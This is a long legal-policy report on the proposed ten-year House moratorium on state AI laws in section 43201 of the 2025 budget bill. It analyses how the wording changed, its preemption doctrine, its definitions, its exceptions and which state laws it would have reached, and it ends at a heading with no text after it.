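# Brett Guthrie's proposed moratorium on state AI laws: what the text said and which laws it would have reached

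## The ban on enforcement and how its wording changed

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The ban, widely known as the AI moratorium, was part of section 43201 of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It came from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, released the text on May 11. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, and President Trump signed the act without it three days later. No court interpreted the moratorium, so any account of its effect has to start from its wording, which changed between the committee and the House floor.

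According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Guthrie called the ban necessary to resolve a patchwork of state regulation; lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. In June, Mueller (2025) reported in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban* that Guthrie wanted the pause to last long enough for Congress to write federal standards, expected the Senate to shorten it, and conceded "we didn't socialize it" enough among fellow Republicans. Two weeks later, he argued that the country needed a national standard to beat China and told critics, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). Section 43201 contained no federal standard and did not tie the length of the ban to Congress passing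 one.

### A ban inside a budget bill

H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a fast track for laws that change spending, revenue or the debt limit. As Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. (Kevin Frazier is a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, the think tank that published their guide.) However, the Byrd rule lets senators strike a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim.

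The section containing the moratorium opens by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and improve its cybersecurity. The moratorium follows as subsection (c). Supporters cited the money as the link to the budget, while the National Conference of State Legislatures and other opponents answered that the ban's main effect was to limit state authority. In the House version, the two parts had no legal connection. States received none of the $500 million, and the ban applied to them however Commerce spent it. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium more closely to federal spending by making broadband grants conditional on a state pausing its AI rules. The Senate parliamentarian later ruled that the moratorium met the budget rules.

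The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium 29–24 on May 14, after rejecting an amendment by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to delete it, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The Markup reports a 30–24 vote on the committee's budget bill, which may have been a separate vote. The Budget Committee voted the bill down on May 16, then approved it a few days later. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the Budget Committee's draft report, says the committee's job was to combine the submissions of eleven committees "without substantive revision", and its introduction does not mention AI.

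The new wording came just before the House vote, when the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, proposed a substitute text for the whole bill. The closed rule in the committee's *House Report 119-113* treated that substitute as already adopted, so members never voted separately on the revised moratorium. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Preemption is "express" when Congress writes it into the statute, as in the proposed moratorium, and any dispute is then about which state laws the wording covers.

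When a statute's wording is unclear, courts can apply the presumption against preemption. Under it, judges leave states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare in place unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Frazier and Thierer expected that the presumption might lead courts to read the moratorium narrowly, though they note that lawyers dispute its use in express preemption cases. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply any presumption to an express preemption clause and relied on the plain wording, so a state defending its AI law could not have counted on the presumption.

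Some opponents also argued that Congress lacked the power to pass such a ban. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) relays this objection from the law firm DLA Piper, which based it on the Tenth Amendment. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures and that a preemption clause must, in substance, regulate private actors. The moratorium's wording, "no State ... may enforce", reads like an order to states, but so does the similar wording of the Airline Deregulation Act, which *Murphy* treated as valid because its effect is to give airlines a federal right to be free of state rules. AI companies could have claimed a similar right. This defense of the moratorium is weaker for laws that bind only a state's own agencies.

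### The two House versions

The enacted H.R. 1 no longer contains the moratorium, so the wording has to come from two earlier official prints. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025) as reported to the House carries the committee text, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* as passed on May 22 carries the House-passed text. Both versions of the ban applied to artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems and automated decision systems (roughly, software whose scores or recommendations shape human decisions). This report calls all three covered technology.

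| | Committee text | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| What the state law does | "regulating" covered technology | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" covered technology |
| Which technology | any | technology "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Whose law | "any law or regulation" | a law or regulation of the enforcing state or its subdivisions |
| Place of the ten-year phrase | end of the sentence | directly after "enforce" |
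| Provisions carrying criminal penalties | no exception | exempt |
| Commerce can spend the $500 million until | September 2035 | September 2034 |

A spokesperson for the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the updates came after consultation, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' news report *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

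Several commentators missed the changes. An article in the National Law Review reported the May 22 vote but quoted the committee text as though the House had passed it. Tech Policy Press's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* called the measure "largely unchanged" apart from the new criminal-penalty exception. Some apparent disagreements about the moratorium's reach arise partly because people were reading different versions of the text.

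### "Enforce"

Both versions prohibited only enforcement. States could still have passed AI laws, and their existing ones would have remained law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the same point in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, and added that few states would bother to pass laws they could not enforce.

Other writers described the ban less precisely. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), Iskandar Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), rates individual state laws by their likelihood of being "voided". The Transparency Coalition wrote that the clause would "effectively nullify" state AI laws. Even Frazier and Thierer, who were friendlier to the moratorium, described it as preventing states from "making or enforcing" AI-specific rules.

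The difference would have mattered most when the ban expired, because states could then have enforced their existing laws again, whereas legislatures would have had to pass voided laws again. Because the House-passed text put the ten-year phrase right after "enforce", it prohibited acts of enforcement within the ten years. On that reading, a state attorney general could have sued in year eleven over conduct from year nine, provided the state's time limit for suing had not run out. A careful company would therefore have had some reason to keep complying during the ban.

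Many state AI laws let an injured person sue, but the moratorium named only states and their subdivisions. It is therefore unclear whether a private citizen's lawsuit against a company under a state statute would have counted as the state enforcing its law.

Whether the ban covers private suits can be argued either way. The plaintiff is not a state, and Congress could have written that no *person* may enforce such laws. On the other hand, a state court enters the judgment and state officers collect on it. Cantwell took the broader view, listing the private right of action for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes among the things the moratorium would block, but she did not argue from the word "enforce". The rule of construction, which lists what the ban does not block, gives her reading some support. It names "civil liability" among the burdens that can make a state law lose its protection,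 so whoever drafted it evidently expected the ban to reach some liability laws. But attorneys general also bring civil cases, so the phrase "civil liability" would have an effect even if private suits fell outside the ban.

Under the broad reading, the same claim might also fail in state court but go ahead in federal court, if the moratorium blocked private suits only because state courts are arms of the state. A federal court is not a "State", and plaintiffs can often bring state-law claims there when the parties come from different states. A judge would probably try to avoid these conflicting outcomes, either by letting both suits proceed or by treating the state law as displaced everywhere, but the text contains no clear instruction.

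### "Any law or regulation"

Much American liability law, including the rules on negligence and defective products, developed largely through court decisions rather than legislation. This body of law is called common law. Frazier and Thierer list "court-based common law remedies" among the protections that would have survived, along with civil rights law and consumer protection.

*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a woman killed by an outboard motor's propeller, is a close precedent for interpreting this phrase. The Federal Boat Safety Act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set certain boat safety standards. The Supreme Court held unanimously that those words did not cover common-law claims. It reasoned that "law", next to "regulation", most naturally means a rule that a legislature or agency has enacted.

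Some differences from the boat statute support reading the moratorium to cover common law. The boat statute also had a separate clause preserving liability at common law, and section 43201 had none. The moratorium said "any law" where the boat statute said "a law", and its rule of construction mentioned "civil liability". Still, an ordinary negligence claim against an AI company could have survived in two ways. A court could hold that common law was not a "law or regulation" of the relevant kind, or that negligence qualified for an exception as a generally applicable law, meaning one that does not single out AI. A new court-made duty that applied only to AI developers could have survived only in the first way.

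### "Limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating"

The widest disagreement was over the word "regulating", which neither version defined. A law can regulate AI by name, or it can regulate something else, such as the handling of personal data, and also apply to AI.

In their June 3 guide, based on the House-passed text, Frazier and Thierer lean toward the narrow meaning. In places they state it without qualification, writing that the moratorium "specifically targets laws and regulations that single out AI". Elsewhere they call it a "key question" whether the ban covered only laws aimed directly at AI or also general laws that affect AI incidentally, and they rely on the presumption against preemption to favor the narrow answer.

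Haykel reads "regulating" broadly in both the House-passed text and the Senate's June 5 version, which used the same phrase. Haykel tests this reading on Texas's general data privacy law, HB 4, which is not aimed at AI but lets consumers opt out of automated profiling that feeds into important decisions about them. Haykel rates it as "possible" that the ban would reach HB 4. Haykel acknowledges that a court might confine the ban to laws whose title or main focus is AI, but says this would conflict with "the plain meaning" of the proposal.

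Haykel's reading fits the wording better. A rule that limits when a company may run an automated profile restricts an automated decision system, whatever the act is called. The section's structure also supports this reading, because if "regulating" already meant "singling out AI", the exception for generally applicable laws would be almost unnecessary. The narrow reading is still arguable, since Congress often adds such exceptions out of caution to confirm existing limits. But if *Franklin* removes the presumption, the narrow reading loses its main support.

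The effect of adding "limiting, restricting, or otherwise" before "regulating" depends largely on how a court would have read the words. Frazier and Thierer quote the legal scholar Barak Orbach's point that regulation often enables an activity without restricting it. Under the committee text, a state program of voluntary AI standards might therefore have counted as "regulating". In the House-passed text, the word follows "limiting" and "restricting", and courts commonly read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Read that way, "otherwise regulating" means other kinds of constraint, and the ban would not have reached the voluntary program. A challenger to a state law would have argued that "limiting" widened the ban, since a law can limit AI in practice without being intended to regulate it.

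The broadest reading came more than a year after the vote. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argued that the House text would have prevented local efforts to limit AI data centers. The definition of an AI system did include hardware, but a county that caps a building's size or water use is regulating land and water, and it is a big stretch to call that regulating an AI system. A county ordinance that banned AI data centers by name would have been much easier to challenge.

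### "Entered into interstate commerce"

These four words, new in the House-passed text, would have spared few laws aimed at private companies, because most AI products are sold or offered online across the country. They matter more for laws about a state's own use of AI. Congress's power to override the states here rests on its authority over interstate commerce, and Guthrie cited the Commerce Clause when he defended the ban.

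New Hampshire's HB 1688, a 2024 law, forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Cantwell lists it as blocked, along with a Maryland law that requires agencies to assess high-risk AI and a New York law that makes agencies disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Haykel rates the New Hampshire law "unlikely" to be blocked, because it does not appear to regulate AI "in connection with interstate commerce", and says the same of a California law on state agencies' use of generative AI.

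Haykel and Cantwell worked from slightly different texts. Both versions Haykel reviewed contained the interstate-commerce words. Cantwell's summary mixes versions. It describes the House provision in the committee's language, as a ban on laws "regulating" AI, then turns to the Senate's June 5 text, and later assumes an exemption for criminal penalties that only the House-passed text contained.

Even so, Cantwell's conclusion fits the House-passed words better than Haykel's does. In that text the phrase describes the technology, so the test is whether the AI system has entered interstate commerce, not whether the state law concerns commerce. A chatbot that New Hampshire buys from a California company has plainly entered it. A tool that the state's own programmers wrote for one agency probably has not. Cantwell makes nearly the same distinction, writing that states could still govern their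 own development of AI but not their purchase and use of commercially available systems. Haykel comes closer to this view on a Maine law that restricts facial surveillance by public officials, rating it "possible" because the law also bars officials from making agreements with outside parties.

New Hampshire would have had a better defense that did not depend on the commerce phrase. A legislature that tells its own agencies what software they may use is managing the state government, and courts require very clear language before they let a federal statute interfere with that. *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) concerned a federal law that stopped states from barring "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. Missouri had barred its own cities from doing so, and the Supreme Court let the Missouri law stand because "any entity" was not clear enough to limit a state's power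 over its own subdivisions. The moratorium never mentioned a state's control of its own agencies, so a court that followed *Nixon* could have let HB 1688 stand even where the agency's software came from another state.

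## What counted as AI or an automated decision system

The moratorium applied only to state laws about covered technology, so a state could also have defended a law by showing that it concerned something else. The broad definitions in subsection (d) of section 43201 would have made that defense difficult. The subsection defined artificial intelligence, AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and the last of these included statistical formulas that most people would not call AI. Much of the argument about the moratorium's reach came from the definition of automated decision systems.

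### Artificial intelligence, models and systems

The House borrowed its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute on federal AI research, now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). The definition's first sentence describes a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The second describes AI systems as taking in information about an environment, automatically building a model from it, and using the model to arrive at "options for information or action".

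It is unclear whether the second sentence is a requirement or only a description. A simple thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, so it might qualify under the first sentence alone. But it builds no model of the room, so it would not qualify if both sentences must be met. A court would have had good reason to require both, since the first covers much ordinary software.

Congress also wrote the definition before chatbots became popular, and its list of outputs does not mention text or images. Haykel treats it as an open question whether the moratorium's definitions cover tools that make synthetic content. They probably do, because a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a House voting on AI in 2025 is very unlikely to have meant to leave out ChatGPT.

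The definitions of AI models and AI systems both build on this one, so a program that does not use AI in the borrowed sense is neither. An AI model is a "software component" that "implements artificial intelligence technology" and produces outputs from a defined set of inputs. An AI system is a piece of hardware, a data system, a tool or a utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part".

Without the words "in part," the definition of a system might include only products that do their main work with AI, such as a chatbot. Those words extend it to an ordinary car whose emergency brake uses AI to recognize pedestrians, and to a hospital records database with an AI search box. Read literally, the definition would make a state rule about the car's tires a regulation of an AI system. A court would probably have looked for some link between the rule and the part of the product that uses AI, although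 the definition does not require one.

Both definitions closely match those in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order's list of AI systems included "software" and "application", as does the Senate version that Haykel quotes, but the House list has neither word. A state that argued from this omission that a stand-alone app was not an AI system would probably have failed, because "tool" and "utility" are everyday words for software, and the model inside the app would count in its own right.

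### The three tests for an automated decision system

The fourth definition does not depend on the first. To count as an automated decision system, a tool had to pass three tests:

1. It is a "computational process derived from" machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
2. It "issues a simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
3. It does so "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

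The word "or" in the first test means a tool can pass without any AI. Suppose a credit union uses its old loans to work out how income, debt and missed payments relate to repayment. It turns the results into a formula that scores each new applicant from 0 to 100. A loan officer ranks the applicants by score and approves them from the top until the money runs out. Lenders have used formulas like this since the 1950s.

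The formula passes the first test because it comes from statistical modeling. Calculating a score now takes only a little arithmetic, but "derived from" refers to the origin of the process. The score is a simplified output, which satisfies the second test. The formula meets the third because the ranking largely determines who gets a loan, even though a person signs the approvals. Lawyers could dispute whether the formula is also artificial intelligence, but the moratorium would cover it either way.

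If the credit union instead used a program that only sorted applications by arrival date, the program would fail the first two tests, because it has no statistical model and issues no score or recommendation. A program that uses machine learning to translate an applicant's letter into English passes the first test but fails the second, because a full translation is not a simplified output. The moratorium would still cover the translation program, but as an AI system rather than an automated decision system.

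That last example counts against a claim by the civil rights lawyer David Brody. In Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, Brody argued that the automated decision system definition is so broad that "the other terms become mostly irrelevant". His claim is nearly true of software that scores or sorts people. But chatbots and image generators mostly produce long or complex outputs, so a law about them would fall under the moratorium mainly because of the AI definitions.

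The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Protecting Consumers from AI Harms* suggests that the term seems to include "any process that uses a computer". That is slightly too broad, as the list of applications by date shows. But section 43201 doesn't define "data analytics", and a spreadsheet that flags everyone with more than three missed payments could plausibly qualify. The second and third tests therefore have to narrow the definition more than the first does.

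The word "to" makes the third test ambiguous. It could mean that the maker or user intends the output to influence a decision, or only that the output has this effect. The test also sets no minimum for how important the decision must be. A weather app that gives a 70 percent chance of rain issues a score from a statistical model, and people use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A judge might have relied on the word "materially" to exclude trivial cases, but that word more naturally describes how much the output affects the decision than how much the decision matters.

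Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, a law journal article on the rejected moratorium, refers to the section's "statutory silence on definitions" and then to its definition of a "covered entity". Both statements are wrong about the House-passed text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces in full. Subsection (d) defines all three covered technologies, and the section never uses the term "covered entity". Hung also suggests that recommendation engines that "influence but do not decide" may be a gray area. The definition of an automated decision system mostly settles this, since it names recommendations and requires only material influence. Hung's better question is whether training data counts. A dataset on its own is not a software component, so the moratorium would have to reach a law about datasets some other way, for example if the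 law placed duties on the developers of AI models.

### Social media feeds

The dispute over breadth was mostly about laws that legislators had not written with AI in mind. For example, New York's 2024 Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before showing minors feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user. Companies may still show posts in chronological order without consent.

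The feeds that New York restricts fit the definition of an automated decision system fairly well, because software scores each post and the scores determine what the user sees next. A chronological feed is more like the credit union's list of applications and would not meet the definition. In effect, the New York law limits when a company may use covered technology but leaves it free to use a simpler alternative.

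The House definition does not limit "decision making" to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. New York's best reply would have been that the phrase means only such decisions, which would exclude choosing the next video. Even if a court had agreed, most modern feeds would still count as AI systems because they make recommendations in a virtual environment. Haykel rates the law only as "possible" to be blocked, partly because the moratorium's drafters do not appear to have had it in mind. That is a fair point about their aims, but the definitions give it little support.

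Haykel gives the same rating to a Utah law that bans autoplay and infinite scroll for minors, but that law has a stronger defense. Infinite scroll loads more posts when the user reaches the bottom of the page, and on its own it does not score or recommend anything. A challenger would have had to argue that the whole platform is an AI system because it runs partly on AI, and that any rule about its design therefore regulates an AI system.

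Some conservatives also read the definition broadly. Cochrane (2025), a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in the Fox News op-ed *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* that the definition could capture TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's recommendations. Cochrane argued that this also endangered laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent for minors on social media. The first claim is right, but the second is less convincing. Age-check laws control who may open an account, regardless of what the platform recommends, so a challenger would again have needed to treat the entire platform as covered technology.

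Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) applied the definition to "pretty much every content moderation system ever created". This holds for automated filters such as spam filters, whose classification of a post replaces a moderator's decision. A platform that relied only on human moderators would fall outside the definition, but no large platform works that way.

### Profiling and privacy laws

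Many state privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, which usually means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or finances. Cantwell lists 17 states with this right. All 17 also require companies to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing, including profiling.

In Texas, the opt-out applies to "solely automated processing" that feeds into a decision with "legal or similarly significant effects". Nearly all profiling of this kind would count as an automated decision system, because it uses data analysis to reach a judgment about a person and someone acts on that judgment. The House definition is wider than the Texas one because it also covers scores that a human weighs before deciding. Texas would therefore have had little success arguing that its opt-out concerned some other technology. Its better argument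 was that a law must target AI to count as "regulating" it.

Zweifel-Keegan made a similar comparison with California in *Policy analysis*, written in May 2025 for the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. California's privacy regulator was then drafting rules for automated decision-making technology, which it described as systems that "replace human decision making". The moratorium's definition repeated that phrase and added systems that "materially influence" decisions. It would clearly have covered a lender's scoring tool that a loan officer can overrule but usually follows, while the California draft might not have. California therefore could not have saved its rules from the moratorium by defining the technology more narrowly than Congress did.

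Frazier and Thierer were more optimistic about privacy laws, expecting the California Consumer Privacy Act and similar laws to remain enforceable because they apply to businesses that handle personal data, whatever technology those businesses use. They accepted that a provision aimed only at AI might not survive. Cantwell also thought it unlikely that the moratorium would block privacy laws "in their entirety", but the two sides disagreed about how much of a privacy law counts as being about AI.

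Frazier and Thierer's examples don't fit the moratorium's definitions well. They contrast AI models with "other data analytics tools", as if the moratorium didn't cover the latter, but a data analytics tool that scores people is an automated decision system. They also advise states worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen their general rules "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". Such a law would single out a covered technology almost by name, since it would apply to a credit union's formula but not to a loan officer who decides alone. A state would have been safer writing a rule for all lending decisions, though that rule would still have had to qualify as a generally applicable law.

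The moratorium's wording leaves some doubt about the shared assumption that most of each privacy law would have survived. It barred enforcement of "any law or regulation" that regulated covered technology, while its exception for criminal penalties referred to "any provision of a law or regulation". A company could have argued from this difference that one profiling clause made the whole act unenforceable. Courts would probably have rejected such a drastic result, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by using "provision" in both places.

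Zweifel-Keegan also raises the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. A fingerprint time clock could be an automated decision system, since it classifies each print as a match or not and replaces a supervisor's check. But the Illinois act applies when the company collects the print, even if no software compares it with another, so the act is easier to defend against the moratorium than a right to opt out of profiling.

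### Rent-setting software

Bans on rent-setting algorithms are the clearest case among the laws not written as general AI regulation. This software analyzes data about local rents and vacancies and recommends a price for each apartment, which the landlord can accept or change. It meets all three tests whether or not it uses machine learning. Cantwell lists bans in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis as laws the moratorium would block. The cities would have had difficulty arguing that they were regulating something else, because the bans restrict the software itself.

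The American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025) accused the bill's supporters of trying to shield RealPage, a leading maker of rent-setting software, and other companies "from any sort of accountability". This is an exaggeration, because the moratorium restricted only states and localities and would not have affected the antitrust suit that the US Justice Department brought against RealPage in 2024. But the cities would have lost the use of their bans, which were simpler to enforce than antitrust law, which generally requires proof of an unlawful agreement or monopoly.

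### The narrower draft of 2026

A later House proposal avoided most of these disputes by covering much less. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, section 121 would for three years bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

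| | House-passed text, 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems | AI models |
| What the state law regulates | the technology, at any stage | the development of models |
| Must the law target AI? | disputed | yes ("specifically") |
| Length | ten years | three years |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft's preemption would not apply after a model is deployed or to laws of general applicability. New York's limits on feeds, the profiling opt-outs and the rent-setting bans concern how companies use software, so the draft probably would not preempt them. DLA Piper reaches the same conclusion about laws on companion chatbots. It says the draft would more likely block laws that place duties on developers, including three state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models).

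"Development" could still cover many state laws. State lawmakers called the provision "extremely broad as written" in a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They argued that it would override laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws meant to keep developers from building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. The first example is convincing because training is part of development. The second depends on whether a state regulates development, for example by requiring tests of a hiring model before release, or regulates use, for example by banning the use of a discriminatory model to reject applicants.

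The lawmakers also objected that the draft offered no federal framework to replace the state protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists federal requirements in the draft on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but describes them as rules for frontier AI. The preemption clause also covers smaller models, so a state could lose its rules on developing those models without these federal requirements replacing them.

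The Institute for Law & AI describes the act as a discussion draft that had not been introduced. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of House members introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

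## The exceptions and how they fit together

A state could still have enforced a law regulating covered technology if the law fell under an exception in subsection (c)(2), the rule of construction. Supporters of the moratorium relied on this subsection when they said that ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination would still apply to AI. Whether they were right depends largely on the meaning of "and" in the subsection.

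### The order of the tests

Under the House-passed text, which the Transparency Coalition reprinted in full, a state would have asked up to three questions about its law:

1. Does the law limit, restrict or otherwise regulate covered technology? If not, the state can enforce it and needs no exception.
2. Does violating a particular provision carry a criminal penalty? If so, branch (B) lets the state enforce that provision "to the extent that" it does.
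3. Does the law fit branch (A), which has three conditions?
   - (i) The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helps its adoption.
   - (ii) The law imposes no substantive requirement on covered technology. There are two exceptions: requirements imposed under federal law, and requirements under a generally applicable law that apply "in the same manner" to comparable systems outside the definitions.
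   - (iii) The law imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems outside the definitions.

The requirements listed in (ii) include design rules, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees, so a fee comes under both (ii) and (iii).

### "And"

The list describes "any law or regulation that" has these features, and the word "and" joins (ii) and (iii), so in ordinary grammar a law needs all three. A general consumer protection law would therefore not meet (i), because its purpose is to protect buyers, not to spread AI.

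The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that neither the committee text nor the House-passed text appeared to support the claimed exemption for generally applicable laws. Weil did not discuss the grammar, but David Brody did in Tech Policy Press. Brody thought it "practically impossible" to satisfy both (i) and (ii), since (i) is about special treatment for AI and (ii) is about equal treatment. That is an overstatement. If a state repealed a rule that a doctor must sign off on every AI reading of an X-ray, the repeal would help AI, impose no requirement and charge no fee, so it would meet all three conditions.

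Frazier and Thierer instead list the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. They call the clause on general laws a "crucial exception". *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, has a similar list. Even Haykel, a critic of the moratorium, describes general laws as having their own exception.

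But the conditions can't all be separate exceptions. As Brody points out, a law could then qualify under (iii) alone by not charging a fee aimed at technology. Even an outright state ban on chatbots would be exempt if it charged no fee.

A third reading avoids both problems: a law must meet either (i) or (ii), and any fee must also meet (iii). This is probably close to what the drafters wanted, and it would treat most general laws as Frazier and Thierer expected. But the House did not write it that way, even when it revised the connecting words. The committee text joined four conditions with a single "and". Read literally, it required a law to have two primary purposes, removing legal obstacles and streamlining procedures. The House-passed text merged those two into condition (i) and put "or" between them, but it kept the "and" joining the conditions.

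Supporters could have answered that branch (A) would have very little effect under the literal reading. A law that helps AI and imposes nothing on it is hardly "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, so it would rarely need an exception. The words about generally applicable laws would also apply only to acts whose main purpose was to promote AI, and few such acts are general. Still, if a state set up a testing program that waived licensing rules for AI companies but kept them subject to its general fraud law, the clause on general laws could protect the program.

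The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), where a defendant's chance of a lighter drug sentence depended on three conditions joined by "and". The Court found that grammar alone could not settle the meaning, and it rejected a reading that would have made one condition redundant, which helps the supporters. But it also treated the conditions as a checklist and required a defendant to satisfy every item, which is how Brody reads branch (A).

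### General laws that need no exception

The supporters' best argument doesn't depend on the "and". If a general ban on deception regulates selling and not AI, the moratorium doesn't cover it, so it doesn't matter that the ban fails (i). General laws would then survive even if Weil is right about the exception.

Brody replies that a general law regulates a covered system as soon as a state applies the law to one. Condition (ii) gives this reply some support. The drafters might have mentioned general laws only out of caution, but they also required those laws to treat comparable systems equally, which would be pointless if the ban didn't reach any general laws.

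Brody concludes that the moratorium would block all enforcement of state civil law involving "the meaningful use of a computer", possibly including contract law. A court would have been very unlikely to go that far. The Supreme Court often repeats that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and this reading would have Congress suspend most state civil law through a conjunction. A judge would more likely have read "regulating" narrowly or adopted the third reading of branch (A). A general law would face no further test under the narrow reading of "regulating", but would still have to satisfy (ii) under the third reading.

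The moratorium's effect on court-made law is also less clear than some later writing assumes. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch 2026) says the moratorium would have left courts free to develop AI liability standards while blocking state statutes, such as a Rhode Island bill that would have made frontier AI developers strictly liable. But the paper quotes the House-passed text, which does not mention common law. A Senate draft did mention it, so the paper's reading fits that draft better.

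### Comparable functions

A general law that reached condition (ii) would have to apply in the same manner to "models and systems" that are not covered technology but "provide comparable functions". *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, calls this an "unsolvable paradox". The American Association for Justice, a trade group for plaintiffs' lawyers, appears to have written the paper, since the committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* credits the association with a passage from it.

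The association argues that AI usually replaces a person, not another technology, and that the definitions are so broad that any system outside them is too simple to be comparable.

The first point is a serious problem for medical licensing, one of the association's examples. States require people to have a license to diagnose patients. If a company offers an AI diagnosis, the obvious comparison is with a doctor, but a doctor is not a model or a system. The second point is weaker, because some useful software falls outside the definitions, such as a program that applies a manager's written rules and analyzes no data. The association's claim that a self-driving car could do 90 miles per hour in a school zone with immunity is also doubtful, because an older car without AI is plausibly a system with a comparable function, and the speed limit applies to both.

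Brody proposes drawing the line instead at whether someone could perform the function without a computer. On this view, a ban on racial discrimination by shops might survive the moratorium, because it applies both in stores and online, while a limit on rent-setting software might not. The shop example understates the moratorium's reach unless "system" includes a business's whole way of working, because a sales clerk is no more a system than a doctor is.

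If no comparable system exists, a state could argue that its rule passes automatically because it applies to everyone and so treats nobody differently. That argument works well for the fee condition, which requires only that AI systems be "treated in the same manner as" others. It is harder to make under (ii), which requires that the state's rule "is imposed" on the other systems, because a state can't impose a rule on systems that don't exist. Still, a court might have accepted the argument to save laws that plainly did not discriminate against AI.

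The test also complicates Frazier and Thierer's advice on lending rules for all automated systems. The credit union's scoring formula is covered technology, so a state can't use it as the comparison for an AI model. If the state defined automated systems exactly as Congress did, its law would apply to no uncovered system and would fail (ii). The law would also have to apply to simpler software, such as a program that refuses any loan above a manager's chosen limit of three times the applicant's income.

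Even then, the law would have to be "generally applicable". Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, found no case that does much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI preemption. Bullock was confident only that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. That leaves doubt about laws that never mention AI but clearly respond to it, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act on copying artists' voices, and about laws that did not originate with AI but burden it more than other technology. Bullock expected different courts to reach different conclusions. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* had already warned businesses in May 2025 that the exception could lead to enforcement disputes.

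### Two invented laws
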